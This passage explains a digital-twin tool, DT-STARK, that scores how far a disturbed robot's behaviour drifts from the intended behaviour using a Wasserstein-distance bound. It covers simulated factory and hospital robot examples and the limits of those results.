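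DT-STARK compares the intended behaviour with the behaviour of a disturbed robot, with and without the twin's corrections. In one example, a wheeled robot has to visit a series of points in a factory. The tool gives each state a score *ρ* between 0 and 1, which is the robot's distance from its next point as a fraction of the greatest such distance. The requirement is

$$\max_{u\le t\le v} W\big(\rho(S_t),\rho(S'_t)\big)\le\eta,$$

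where $S_t$ and $S'_t$ are the intended and disturbed distributions of states at step *t*. *W* is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average shift that turns one distribution of scores into the other. If the intended score is always 0.20 and the disturbed score is 0.20 half the time and 0.40 the other half, *W* is 0.10. The robot meets the requirement if *W* never exceeds the limit η between steps *u* and *v*.

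Castiglioni and colleagues made the robot's speed sensor read too low, so the robot braked late and could miss its stops. The twin sent the robot a command to brake when its measured speed was well above the expected value, and to head for the next point if it had fallen behind. These corrections largely cancelled the effect of the faulty sensor. In a second example, a hospital robot carrying medicines had to keep changing direction to avoid obstacles, and the twin also had to stop it from turning too fast.

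The "physical" robot in both examples was simulated, so the results show that the corrections work in simulation, but not that they would work on a real machine. The requirement measures closeness to the intended behaviour, which is useful only if that behaviour is good. The sensor errors were random, so to test the twin against an attacker, an engineer would instead have to search for the sequence of false readings that its corrections handle worst.
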